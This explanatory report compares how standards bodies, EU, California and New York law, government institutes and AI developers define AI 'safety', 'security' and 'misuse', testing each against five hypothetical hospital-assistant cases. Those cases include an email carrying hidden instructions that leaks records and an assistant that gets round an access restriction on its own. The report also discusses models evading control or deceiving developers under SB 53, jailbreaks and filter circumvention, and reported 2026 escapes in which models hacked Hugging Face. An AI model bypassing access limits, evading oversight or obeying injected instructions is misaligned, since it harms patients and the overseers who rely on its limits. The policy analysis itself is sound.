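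The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC limit reasonably foreseeable misuse to lawful behavior in their guidance for standards writers, *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021). They describe it as something people could anticipate from common knowledge of the product and from "lawful and readily predictable human behavior". The user may depart from the instructions on purpose, but acts in good faith and doesn't intend to break the law. This would include standing on a chair but not throwing it at someone.

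CEN and CENELEC distinguish reasonably foreseeable misuse from "abuse". A use is abuse if the manufacturer "could not reasonably know or anticipate" it, or if the user is "fully aware that it is unlawful". Standards writers and manufacturers don't need to consider abuse, except in some areas such as security. Each standards committee decides whether to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, taking the relevant EU laws into account.

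Case 2 is reasonably foreseeable misuse, because the nurse means to help the patient. In case 4, if the user knows that the malicious software is illegal, they are abusing the assistant. CEN and CENELEC would expect an ordinary product standard not to cover that user.

The boundary between reasonably foreseeable misuse and abuse is unclear in places. For example, a clerk might paste patient records into an unapproved AI tool without knowing that the law forbids it. This doesn't fit the main description of reasonably foreseeable misuse, because the behaviour is unlawful, and it isn't abuse, because the clerk isn't fully aware of that. The explanatory text handles the case better because its test is only whether the user intended to act unlawfully, and the clerk didn't.

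Conversely, the description counts some harmless people as abusers. A patient who uses the assistant's voice to teach a parrot to talk is probably using it in a way that no manufacturer could anticipate. This is abuse under the first half of the description, although the explanatory text says that abuse is use in bad faith.

A person can also be malicious within the law, for example by asking the assistant for a stream of unkind messages, hoping to drive a colleague out of a job. The main description would count this as reasonably foreseeable misuse because it is lawful and predictable, but the explanatory text would probably exclude it because it is not in good faith.

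CEN and CENELEC approved the guidance in August 2021 as a set of "common understandings" rather than definitions, because industries use the terms differently. They didn't make it mandatory, but thought it might be useful for a future revision of Guide 51. In July 2025, ISO/IEC confirmed the 2014 edition of Guide 51 instead of revising it, so the international definition still doesn't contain the word "lawful".

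### Predictable crime

A standard may exclude criminals because they are unpredictable or because they are criminals. The reason makes little difference for many products, but a large one for a general-purpose AI model, which has so many users that some criminal use is almost certain.

Suppose one user in 100,000 will try to use an AI system for a crime in a given year. A hospital with 1,000 users has about a 1% chance of having even one such user, and could reasonably say that it didn't expect any. The developer of the underlying model, with 100 million users, should expect about 1,000. It can expect this misuse without knowing who will commit it, just as a chair maker can expect that some people will stand on its chairs.

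CEN and CENELEC suggest judging what is foreseeable from experience with the same or similar products, information about accidents, and knowledge of common human behaviour. A developer that keeps records of harmful requests has plenty of experience with the same product, so the criminal use in case 4 is foreseeable by this standard. It counts as abuse only because the user knows it is unlawful, which means that the condition of good faith alone excludes it.

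AI developers can predict that some people will misuse their systems, just as a company that sells millions of kitchen knives can predict that someone will use one in a stabbing. Few people would want a standard that required knives to be useless for stabbing, since those knives would also be bad at cutting vegetables. Excluding bad-faith users is a decision about what manufacturers should have to prevent, and presenting it as a fact about what they can foresee would be misleading.

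Good faith is also hard to judge from a request alone. A security specialist might ask for malicious software to test the hospital's defences, with the hospital's permission, and a criminal might ask for the same program in the same words. The specialist's use is lawful and may even be an intended use, while the criminal's is abuse. A standards committee can define this distinction, but the developer has to decide what the model should do when a request could come from either.

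A developer that follows Guide 51 as written has good reason to include case 4 in its risk assessment, at least where the software could damage property or health, but one that follows the 2021 guidance can leave it out. Both could report that they had considered all reasonably foreseeable misuse.

The exception for security may not cover case 4. CEN and CENELEC leave abuse to areas such as security, but TS 5723 defines security as resistance to acts designed to harm the system. The user in case 4, who asks for malicious software and gets it, doesn't want to harm the system. If a developer takes its definition of "misuse" from CEN and CENELEC and its definition of "security" from TS 5723, neither its safety team nor its security team has to deal with this user.

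### The European AI standards in 2026

CEN and CENELEC are also writing standards to support the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, which has its own definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Companies care about these standards because, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if the Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system which complies with it meets the corresponding legal requirements. An authority that disagrees has to show why the system doesn't meet them.

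The European Commission asked for standards in ten areas. They include risk management, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but none has "safety" or "misuse" in its name, though risk management might still cover misuse. The standards are for high-risk AI systems, while a voluntary code of practice helps companies meet the EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models. The standards may therefore not apply to a general-purpose model that writes malicious software for a stranger.

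Separate working groups prepared the drafts on trustworthiness and on cybersecurity. DIN, the German standards institute, published *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), its English edition of the draft prEN 18229-1, in July 2026. This first part covers logging, which means keeping records of what a system does. The framework as a whole is meant to provide terms, concepts and general requirements for trustworthy AI, and a method for fitting them to particular uses.

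The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, came out a month earlier. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the draft's scope as organisational and technical solutions for the cybersecurity of high-risk systems. Its list of AI-specific problems includes tampering with training data or ready-made components, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

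These are mostly attacks on the system, so case 3 fits well. Case 4 fits only in part. A jailbreak is arguably an input designed to make the model err, if failing to refuse counts as an error. A plain request for malicious software is not, and the stated scope doesn't clearly cover it. The direction test seems to have shaped this draft more than the intent test.

The separation also differs from TS 5723, where security is a characteristic of trustworthiness. A company that met the European trustworthiness standard might reasonably call its system trustworthy, and a customer used to the international vocabulary might assume that this included protection against attackers. The customer would need to ask about prEN 18282 separately.

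CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, draft report 18347, will explain how those standards relate to each other and to the Act, and give an overview of key terms. It will contain no requirements and will not give companies any presumption that they comply with the law.

### The five cases under each definition

Case 5, in which the assistant gets round an access restriction to finish its task, is hard to classify under the 2021 guidance, whose categories all describe what people do with a product. The user gave the assistant an ordinary task, which is intended use, and the assistant got round the restriction on its own. NIST's definition of "secure" fits better because it covers unauthorised access whether or not a person is behind it. But the breach counts against the assistant's security only if the closed folder is part of the system that the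 hospital is trying to secure.

The safety answers below assume that somebody has checked for the right kind of harm. TR 5469 would give much the same answers as Guide 51, except that an injury must be physical to count as harm.

| | Safety in Guide 51 | Safety in TS 5723 and NIST | Security in TS 5723 | "Secure and resilient" in NIST | Type of use in the 2021 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
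| Case 1: deleted records | Yes, if data count as property or a patient's health suffers | Yes, if the loss endangers health or property under the defined conditions | No, but it is a failure of information security | Unclear: the records are unavailable, but nobody gained unauthorised access | Intended use |
| Case 2: wrong dose | Yes | Only if the defined conditions include nurses asking about doses | No | Perhaps, since resilience extends to misuse | Reasonably foreseeable misuse |
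| Case 3: hidden instructions | No for the leak alone; yes if the attack injures someone | No for the leak alone | Yes, if the system includes the records | Yes | Abuse by an outsider, which security standards may cover |
| Case 4: malicious software | Yes on a literal reading, if the software damages health or property | Only if the defined conditions include harmful requests and the software endangers health or property | No, unless the user attacks a safeguard first | Perhaps, as misuse under resilience | Abuse, if the user knows that it is unlawful |
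| Case 5: access restriction bypassed | Only if the access leads to injury or damage | Only if the access endangers health or property | No, if only people can have intentions | Yes, if the folder is part of the system | Intended use |

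## How laws use the words safety and security

Legal definitions determine who has to do what. If a system counts as a "safety component", or an event as a "critical safety incident", a company has to test the system or report the event; otherwise, it may have no obligation. The EU's AI Act and California's law on the most advanced models both use such terms containing the word "safety", and New York has copied California's terms. None of these laws defines "safety" on its own, and the longer terms cover different combinations of accidents, attacks and misuse.

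### The AI Act's rules for products

Much of the AI Act is product-safety law. Apart from some outright bans, its strictest rules for products apply to providers (roughly, the makers) of "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because the Act lists their use as sensitive, such as screening job applicants. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that need an independent check under other EU laws. Lifts and many medical devices need such a check.

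Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system has to assess the risks from its intended purpose and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Article 3(13) defines this misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. CEN and CENELEC limit the same phrase to lawful use in good faith. The Act's definition has no such limit, so a provider can't assume that it excludes misuse by criminals.

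The definition only helps if the system is high-risk, which depends largely on the purpose the provider declares. A vendor that sold the hospital a dose calculator would probably be selling a medical device, and would have to consider that nurses might misread it. In case 2 the vendor sold a general assistant and told staff not to rely on it for doses. Under these rules, it may have no duty to a patient whose nurse ignores that warning, even if it is predictable that a nurse would.

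### Lifts, water pipes and safety components

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component in Article 3(14). The definition covers a component that "fulfils a safety function", and also one whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. The earlier wording, which SpringLex's *Article 108 Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* reproduces, did not define "safety function". Under the new wording, the "intended purpose" of a component that fulfils a safety function must be to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.

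Under a new Article 6(1a), an AI system isn't a safety component if it is "solely used for non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Suppose the hospital's lifts have an AI controller that learns when shifts change and sends empty lifts to the busy floors. The controller is a convenience, so it isn't a safety component, but an AI sensor that stops the doors closing on a patient's bed is.

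Article 6(1b) limits the exclusion. If a fault in the controller could make a lift move with its doors open, the controller is a safety component even if the provider intended it only for convenience. A component can therefore qualify either because of its purpose or because its failure would endanger health and safety.

The amended definition became law when the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It has little practical effect yet, because the Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules that depend on it. Those rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to products such as lifts. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

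The AI Act also separates safety from security in Recital 55, part of the explanatory text before the articles. The recital covers safety components in critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supplies. Its examples include water-pressure monitors and fire alarm controllers in data centres, but components intended only for cybersecurity should not qualify. A water company's AI pressure monitor can therefore be high-risk while the AI tool that watches its network for intruders is not, even though a failure of either could help an attacker burst a pipe and flood a street.

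The EU has other laws on cybersecurity, which is probably part of the reason for the exclusion. But recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law and can't override its articles, and the list of exclusions in Article 6(1a) doesn't include cybersecurity. A regulator could argue that an intrusion detector whose failure would endanger people is a safety component under Article 6(1b). The provider would point to recital 55, and I'm not confident which side would win.

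Although this category excludes cybersecurity tools, Article 15 still requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses. Under the Omnibus, a system can meet that requirement by satisfying certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products.

### A ban that covers people who mean harm

The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and on systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Its text uses "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for misuse by people who are plainly acting in bad faith.

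A provider breaks the ban by selling a system whose purpose is to make such material. An ordinary image generator can also break it if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must take misuse into account, including, under recital 12, foreseeable attempts to get round them. The ban's term for the technical safeguards is "safety measures", though they are largely meant to stop people who want the prohibited result.

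These rules contain a rough threat model. The provider must plan for a user who rewords a request until the filter lets it through, but it doesn't have to prevent everything a skilled person could do by rebuilding the model, because the ban covers results that need no significant technical modification.

A business using the system breaks the ban only if it uses the system for the purpose of making the material, so accidental generation doesn't count. A provider can break the ban even if it doesn't want anyone to make such images.

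This affects how to read Article 3(13) in case 4, where a user asks for malicious software. Lawyers normally give a defined term the same meaning throughout a law. If "reasonably foreseeable misuse" includes people who deliberately defeat an image filter, I see little reason for it to exclude those who deliberately ask a high-risk system for malicious software. A provider could reply that the ban is a special rule for two kinds of material, and that recital 12 had to mention circumvention because the phrase doesn't normally include it. The broader reading seems better to me because the definition doesn't mention good faith.

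### Models without a particular purpose

Article 3(13) of the EU AI Act defines misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose. This definition makes sense for a lift controller, but a general-purpose model that drafts letters, writes code and answers chemistry questions has no single purpose.

Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act use the idea of "systemic risk" for the most capable of these models. A systemic risk comes from such a model's capabilities, can spread widely, and has a significant effect on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to things such as public health, safety, public security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to be covered if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Recital 110 mentions both intentional misuse and unintended problems of control.

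The developer must test the model, including with hostile inputs, and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. These duties cover deliberate misuse from the start and don't depend on whether the user acted in good faith.

The "Safety and Security" chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, requires developers who follow it to always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. The first two mostly involve deliberate misuse.

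The chapter's division between safety and security roughly follows the direction test. Its "safety mitigations" include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and filtering the model's inputs and outputs. Its "security mitigations" protect the model from theft and unauthorised access, and the developer must specify which kinds of attacker they are meant to stop. Refusing to write malicious software in case 4 is therefore a safety measure under the Code.

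The Code has less legal force than the harmonised standards for high-risk systems. According to the European Union's Omnibus, codes of practice give no presumption of conformity, although developers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

The AI Act can use both senses of safety because it applies them to different things. If one company trains a very capable general-purpose model and builds a lift controller on it, the company has two sets of duties. For the controller, it must consider how a lift might injure someone, in normal use or when people use it wrongly. For the model, it must also consider what a terrorist might learn from it. An executive who reports that the company "meets the AI Act's safety requirements" could mean either set of duties.

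### What counts as a safety incident in California

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers "frontier models", which are trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its most extensive duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law mainly requires disclosure. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft, the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

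One duty is to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI policy documents, lists four kinds of incident. One of them, harm from a "catastrophic risk", has three forms, and the table gives each its own row, making six in all. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model.

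| What happens | How much harm it takes | What kind of event it is |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without permission | A death or bodily injury | Theft or tampering |
| Catastrophic risk: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars of property damage | Deliberate misuse |
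| Catastrophic risk: with no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft by a human | The same | Unauthorised action by the model, or deliberate misuse if someone set it loose |
| Catastrophic risk: the model evades the control of its developer or user | The same | Unauthorised action by the model |
| Loss of control of the model | A death or bodily injury | Unauthorised action by the model, or perhaps an accident |
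| The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | None, but the behaviour has to show materially increased catastrophic risk | Unauthorised action by the model |

"Safety" here covers theft and helping a terrorist but almost no ordinary accidents, which might surprise an engineer. The law's opening findings do mention "both malicious uses and malfunctions". But if a model gives wrong medical advice and a patient dies, that fits none of the rows unless the mistake counts as a "loss of control", which SB 53 doesn't define.

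The amount of harm matters as much as its cause in deciding what a developer must report. If a model evades control and one person breaks an arm as a result, the developer has to report it. If a terrorist uses a model's expert help to kill 40 people, then on a plain reading the developer doesn't have to report it unless the attack also does over a billion dollars of damage. Stealing the weights of the most capable model in the world isn't a critical safety incident if nobody is hurt.

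The definitions also leave a gap around cybercrime. The weapons row doesn't cover software, and the cyberattack row applies only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Neither row seems to cover a criminal who asks a model for malicious software and then carries out the attack personally, even if it does two billion dollars of damage. The findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the legislature's concerns, but the definitions cover only part of it.

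Earlier drafts of SB 53 required a "safety and security protocol". According to a later analysis by the California Legislature, amendments turned this into a "frontier AI framework", which only large developers have to produce. The new name omits "security", but the framework still has to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights, so the renaming changed the duty much less than limiting it to large developers did.

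### The hack that California's law missed

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53, California's AI safety law, didn't cover the incident, and that the law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company then asked the state to strengthen the law.

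A serious hack can fall outside the definition in the table. If nobody is hurt and the damage is under a billion dollars, the only row that could still apply is the one about deceiving the developer, and deceiving the victim of the hack doesn't count. That row also excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it, and it requires evidence that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Despite the gap, California's attorney general opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and then served a subpoena demanding more details about the security of its models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

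SB 53 also requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. A developer's promises can therefore become legal duties, and vaguely worded promises are harder to break. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported one alleged breach. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had failed to do so for its latest models.

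SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that called its model safe while hiding evidence that it could help someone build a biological weapon could violate SB 53. Hiding evidence that the model often gets drug doses wrong would fall under other laws, such as consumer protection law.

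SB 53 provides for a yearly review of some of its definitions, with the first due by 1 January 2027. The review covers "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who has duties under the law. It doesn't cover "critical safety incident".

### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, now closely follows California's law, SB 53. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines the same four critical safety incidents as SB 53, with the same thresholds. Its findings omit California's phrase about malicious uses and malfunctions, but this changes nothing because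 the definitions are the same.

The two states' incident rules differ mainly in how quickly developers must report. New York gives developers 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. California gives them 15 days from when they discover it. If engineers find strong signs on 1 June that a model has been deceiving them, and finish investigating on 10 June, the New York report could be due on 4 June. The California report would be due on 16 June if they "discovered" the incident when they saw the signs, or on 25 June if they discovered it when they finished investigating. Both states require developers to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

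In November 2026 New York's attorney general announced an AI unit to enforce the RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that large developers must register with a separate state office by 1 January. From 2028 that office will publish a yearly report, in which it can recommend changes to any part of the law, including the definition of an incident.

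### The five cases under each law

The table below assumes that the hospital's assistant runs on a model powerful enough for all three laws to apply. The first column also assumes that the assistant counts as high-risk, which an ordinary office assistant probably wouldn't.

| | AI Act, high-risk systems: does the provider have to deal with it? | AI Act, most capable models: does the developer have to deal with it? | SB 53 and RAISE: does the developer have to report it? |
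|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: deleted records | Yes, as a risk of intended use, if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights | Probably not, because the harm is too local to be a systemic risk | No |
| Case 2: wrong dose | Yes, as reasonably foreseeable misuse | Probably not, for the same reason | No, unless the error counts as a loss of control and injures the patient |
| Case 3: hidden instructions | Yes, under the cybersecurity requirement | Mostly no, because the cybersecurity duty protects the model and not the hospital's files | No, because nobody touched the weights and the leak injured nobody |
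| Case 4: malicious software | Probably, if "misuse" includes bad faith | Yes, if such help could enable large-scale cyberattacks | No, if a person directs the attack |
| Case 5: access restriction bypassed | Yes, if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights | Yes, if it is a sign of a wider loss of control | Only if someone is hurt, or if the model also deceived its developer in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk |

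Most of the answers in the last column would stay the same if California renamed its incidents "critical security incidents", because the statute lists which events count and how much harm they must involve. The harm on the hospital's five bad days is too small for laws about catastrophes. The title of the EU's "Safety and Security" chapter also makes little difference, because the duties depend on systemic risk.

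Word choice matters more where the law leaves a term's meaning open. In case 4, the provider of a high-risk system has to plan for the criminal only if "misuse" includes bad faith. In case 5, suppose the assistant alters a prescription in the closed folder and the patient is injured. If "loss of control" includes an assistant that ignores a hospital's access rules, the developer has 15 days to report the incident in California and, from January, 72 hours in New York. If the phrase means only a model that its developer can no longer stop, the developer may have nothing to report.

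## How governments and AI companies use the words

In 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of its AI institute, and the US government dropped "Safety" from the name of its own. The international network that links such institutes also dropped the word. Much of the testing continued. A new name is weak evidence that an institute's work has changed, because a minister can rename it in one speech but changing what its researchers do takes much longer. AI companies kept using "safety" for work against terrorists and criminals, which the British government now calls "security".

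### Britain's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes his promise that it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme ones. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the next government, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference.

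The UK government explained in its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. "Security" here means national security and protection from crime.

Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", but he also announced changes. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on subjects such as the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would work with the defence ministry's science organisation to assess the most capable models. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

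The institute could drop bias without changing its work only if it had never done much about bias, which was more or less the government's position. Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Sunak's promise doesn't fit that account, but a speech founding the institute is also weak evidence of what its researchers went on to do. Kyle may have been right about how they had spent their time, even though he was narrowing what the institute had promised to cover.

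The government still did some work on bias. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) pointed to his department's Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to deal with bias and discrimination, and to its work on AI assurance. A hospital worried that its assistant gave worse advice to some ethnic groups would have to turn to those programmes for help.

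Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which works to make data and AI benefit society, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" about the exclusion of bias from the AI Security Institute's work. He said it was unclear whether anyone still planned to deal with the harms the AI Security Institute was dropping. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI.

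Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the American research organisation AI Now, had a different objection. She welcomed signs that the institute might examine the risks of using AI in defence, where adversaries could exploit a model's weaknesses or extract sensitive data from it. But she warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that cleared models for use before they were ready, and wanted evaluation insulated from industry partnerships. The government had announced the institute's new name and an agreement with the AI developer Anthropic in the same press release. The agreement makes the demand for independence easy to understand, though it isn't evidence that the institute tests Anthropic's models leniently.

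The objection most relevant to the five hospital cases was that the new focus covered only harms with a clear perpetrator. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington think tank, made it in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), which compared the new focus to ignoring the safety of an aeroplane and worrying only about who the pilot is. An AI system that malfunctions while running an electricity grid could do enormous damage without any criminal involved.

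This criticism is weak because the institute kept working on accidents and loss of control. Kyle wrote in his statement that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. It has also published an incident report on AI agents that took unsanctioned actions during cyber testing. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) links to that report in its account of the summer's events.

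The institute therefore works on serious versions of case 4, in which a user gets malicious software, and case 5, in which the assistant bypasses an access restriction. None of the examples in Kyle's announcement was an attack on an AI system, though many listeners would expect the institute's name to refer to such attacks. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, which appeared soon after the renaming, reported that experts agree that "AI security" means protecting models from threats such as hacking, data breaches and poisoned training data. That meaning is closest to case 3, the email with hidden instructions.

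British policy may still have changed more than the institute did. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes a sharp turn away from AI safety and towards American priorities. Besides the renaming, its main evidence is that Britain and the United States both refused to sign a declaration on AI at a Paris summit the same week. The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance.

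### The American centre's two new names

In June 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute became CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced the change, and the centre stayed inside NIST. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He then promised that the centre would keep commercial AI systems "secure to our national security standards", so he evidently objected to how his predecessors had used the phrase "national security".

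The department gave CAISI a mix of old and new tasks. CAISI was to evaluate AI capabilities that might threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", a kind of danger that the old institute's draft guidance on misuse had also covered. The new tasks were to assess rival countries' AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, and, as a matter of trade policy, to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

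Commentators disagreed about what the change meant. Writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, saw a shift away from accountability to the public and reducing long-term risks, towards innovation, speed and competition.

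Both MacKenzie and Carvao have some evidence on their side. The old institute had set up a taskforce with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies to test models for national security risks. An update to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* reports that the taskforce was still expanding under CAISI in May 2026. That supports MacKenzie on weapons and hacking, while the new tasks support Carvao. The word "demonstrable" could also exclude many risks. In mid-2025 a sceptic could have said that nobody had demonstrated a serious loss of control outside a laboratory, and so left loss of control off the list until the hacks of 2026.

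The centre was renamed a second time because President Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September 2026 to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change had nothing to do with safety or security. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces Trump's dislike of the word "artificial" back to July 2025.

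The American government's use of "SI" is awkward because researchers already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at almost everything. In a government document, "SI" now includes ordinary systems, such as an assistant that sorts a hospital's email. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for example, asks for comments on a draft guide. "Uplift" here means how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, which is as relevant to an ordinary chatbot as to a superhuman machine.

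The centre's circumstances are more informative than its name. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reported that the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had no permanent leader, after one director lasted a few days and the next a few months. In August, Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. Two former officials said that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Some critics feared this would let politics influence the findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more money.

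The draft guide came out 16 days after that story, so the centre is publishing some material. But advice on how to test for uplift doesn't show whether a particular model passed.

### A network without "safety" in its name

Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its mission statement described the members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It kept the same ten members, and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

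The new name describes a method but doesn't specify what the members measure, which could be how often a model gives wrong drug doses, how much it helps a bomb-maker, or how well it writes poetry. This breadth probably made the name easier for ten governments to accept when two of the most prominent had just dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes.

The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reports on a later meeting of the network in Seoul and a document on best practice. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the network's mission was "to make trust the foundation of progress". But if the members find a popular model unreliable, the public should trust it less.

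### "Safety" as the name for everything

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "safety" in the broad sense. Its second edition, published in February 2026, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. Case 4 falls under malicious use, and cases 1 and 5 fall under malfunctions.

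Kyle cited the first edition of the AI Safety Report to explain why the renamed AI Security Institute should study risks from models themselves. The institute also helps to produce the report by providing its secretariat. "Security" in the institute's name and "safety" in the report's title cover many of the same dangers.

AI developers' frontier safety frameworks, the policies that tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, also cover deliberate misuse. The table shows the terms used in three of these frameworks, in the versions in force at the end of 2025.

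| Framework | Safeguards against users who want to do serious harm | Protection of the model from theft |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | "Safeguards against malicious users" | "Security controls" |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | "Deployment mitigations" | "Security mitigations" |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | "Deployment Standard" | "Security Standard" |

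All three used "security" mainly for protecting the model and the company's own systems. This usage follows the direction test, as does the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The same work on biological weapons might be called safety at one of these companies and security at the British institute, although some critics say that the companies' frameworks mostly deliver security as well.

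The companies chose different overall labels. Google DeepMind put "Safety" in its framework's title. Anthropic called its sets of safeguards "AI Safety Levels", though each included a part on security. OpenAI used "Preparedness", which avoids choosing between "safety" and "security".

Similar wording also hid differences in coverage. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had thresholds for a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic had thresholds for weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research, but no formal one for cyberattacks. The request for malicious software in case 4 therefore fell into a category that only two of the three frameworks formally tracked. Even under those two, the request would have mattered only if the harm was on a large scale. OpenAI's framework was about severe harm, which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars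 of damage. None of the three covered harm like the wrong dose given to a patient in case 2, and a customer who saw "safety" on the cover might not have realized this.

### NVIDIA's two definitions

A company can also use both senses in a single document. In 2025, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security firm Lakera published *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*. In an early passage on terminology, they use "security" for "adversarial threats and misuse" and "safety" for undesirable behaviour such as bias and invented facts. They promise to use these definitions consistently.

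The next passage on terminology uses "safety" as the umbrella term for both accidents and attacks. A few pages later, safety covers harm from "misalignment, misuse, or system error", so misuse, previously part of security, is now part of safety. The paper then states that it will use "safety" and "security" interchangeably.

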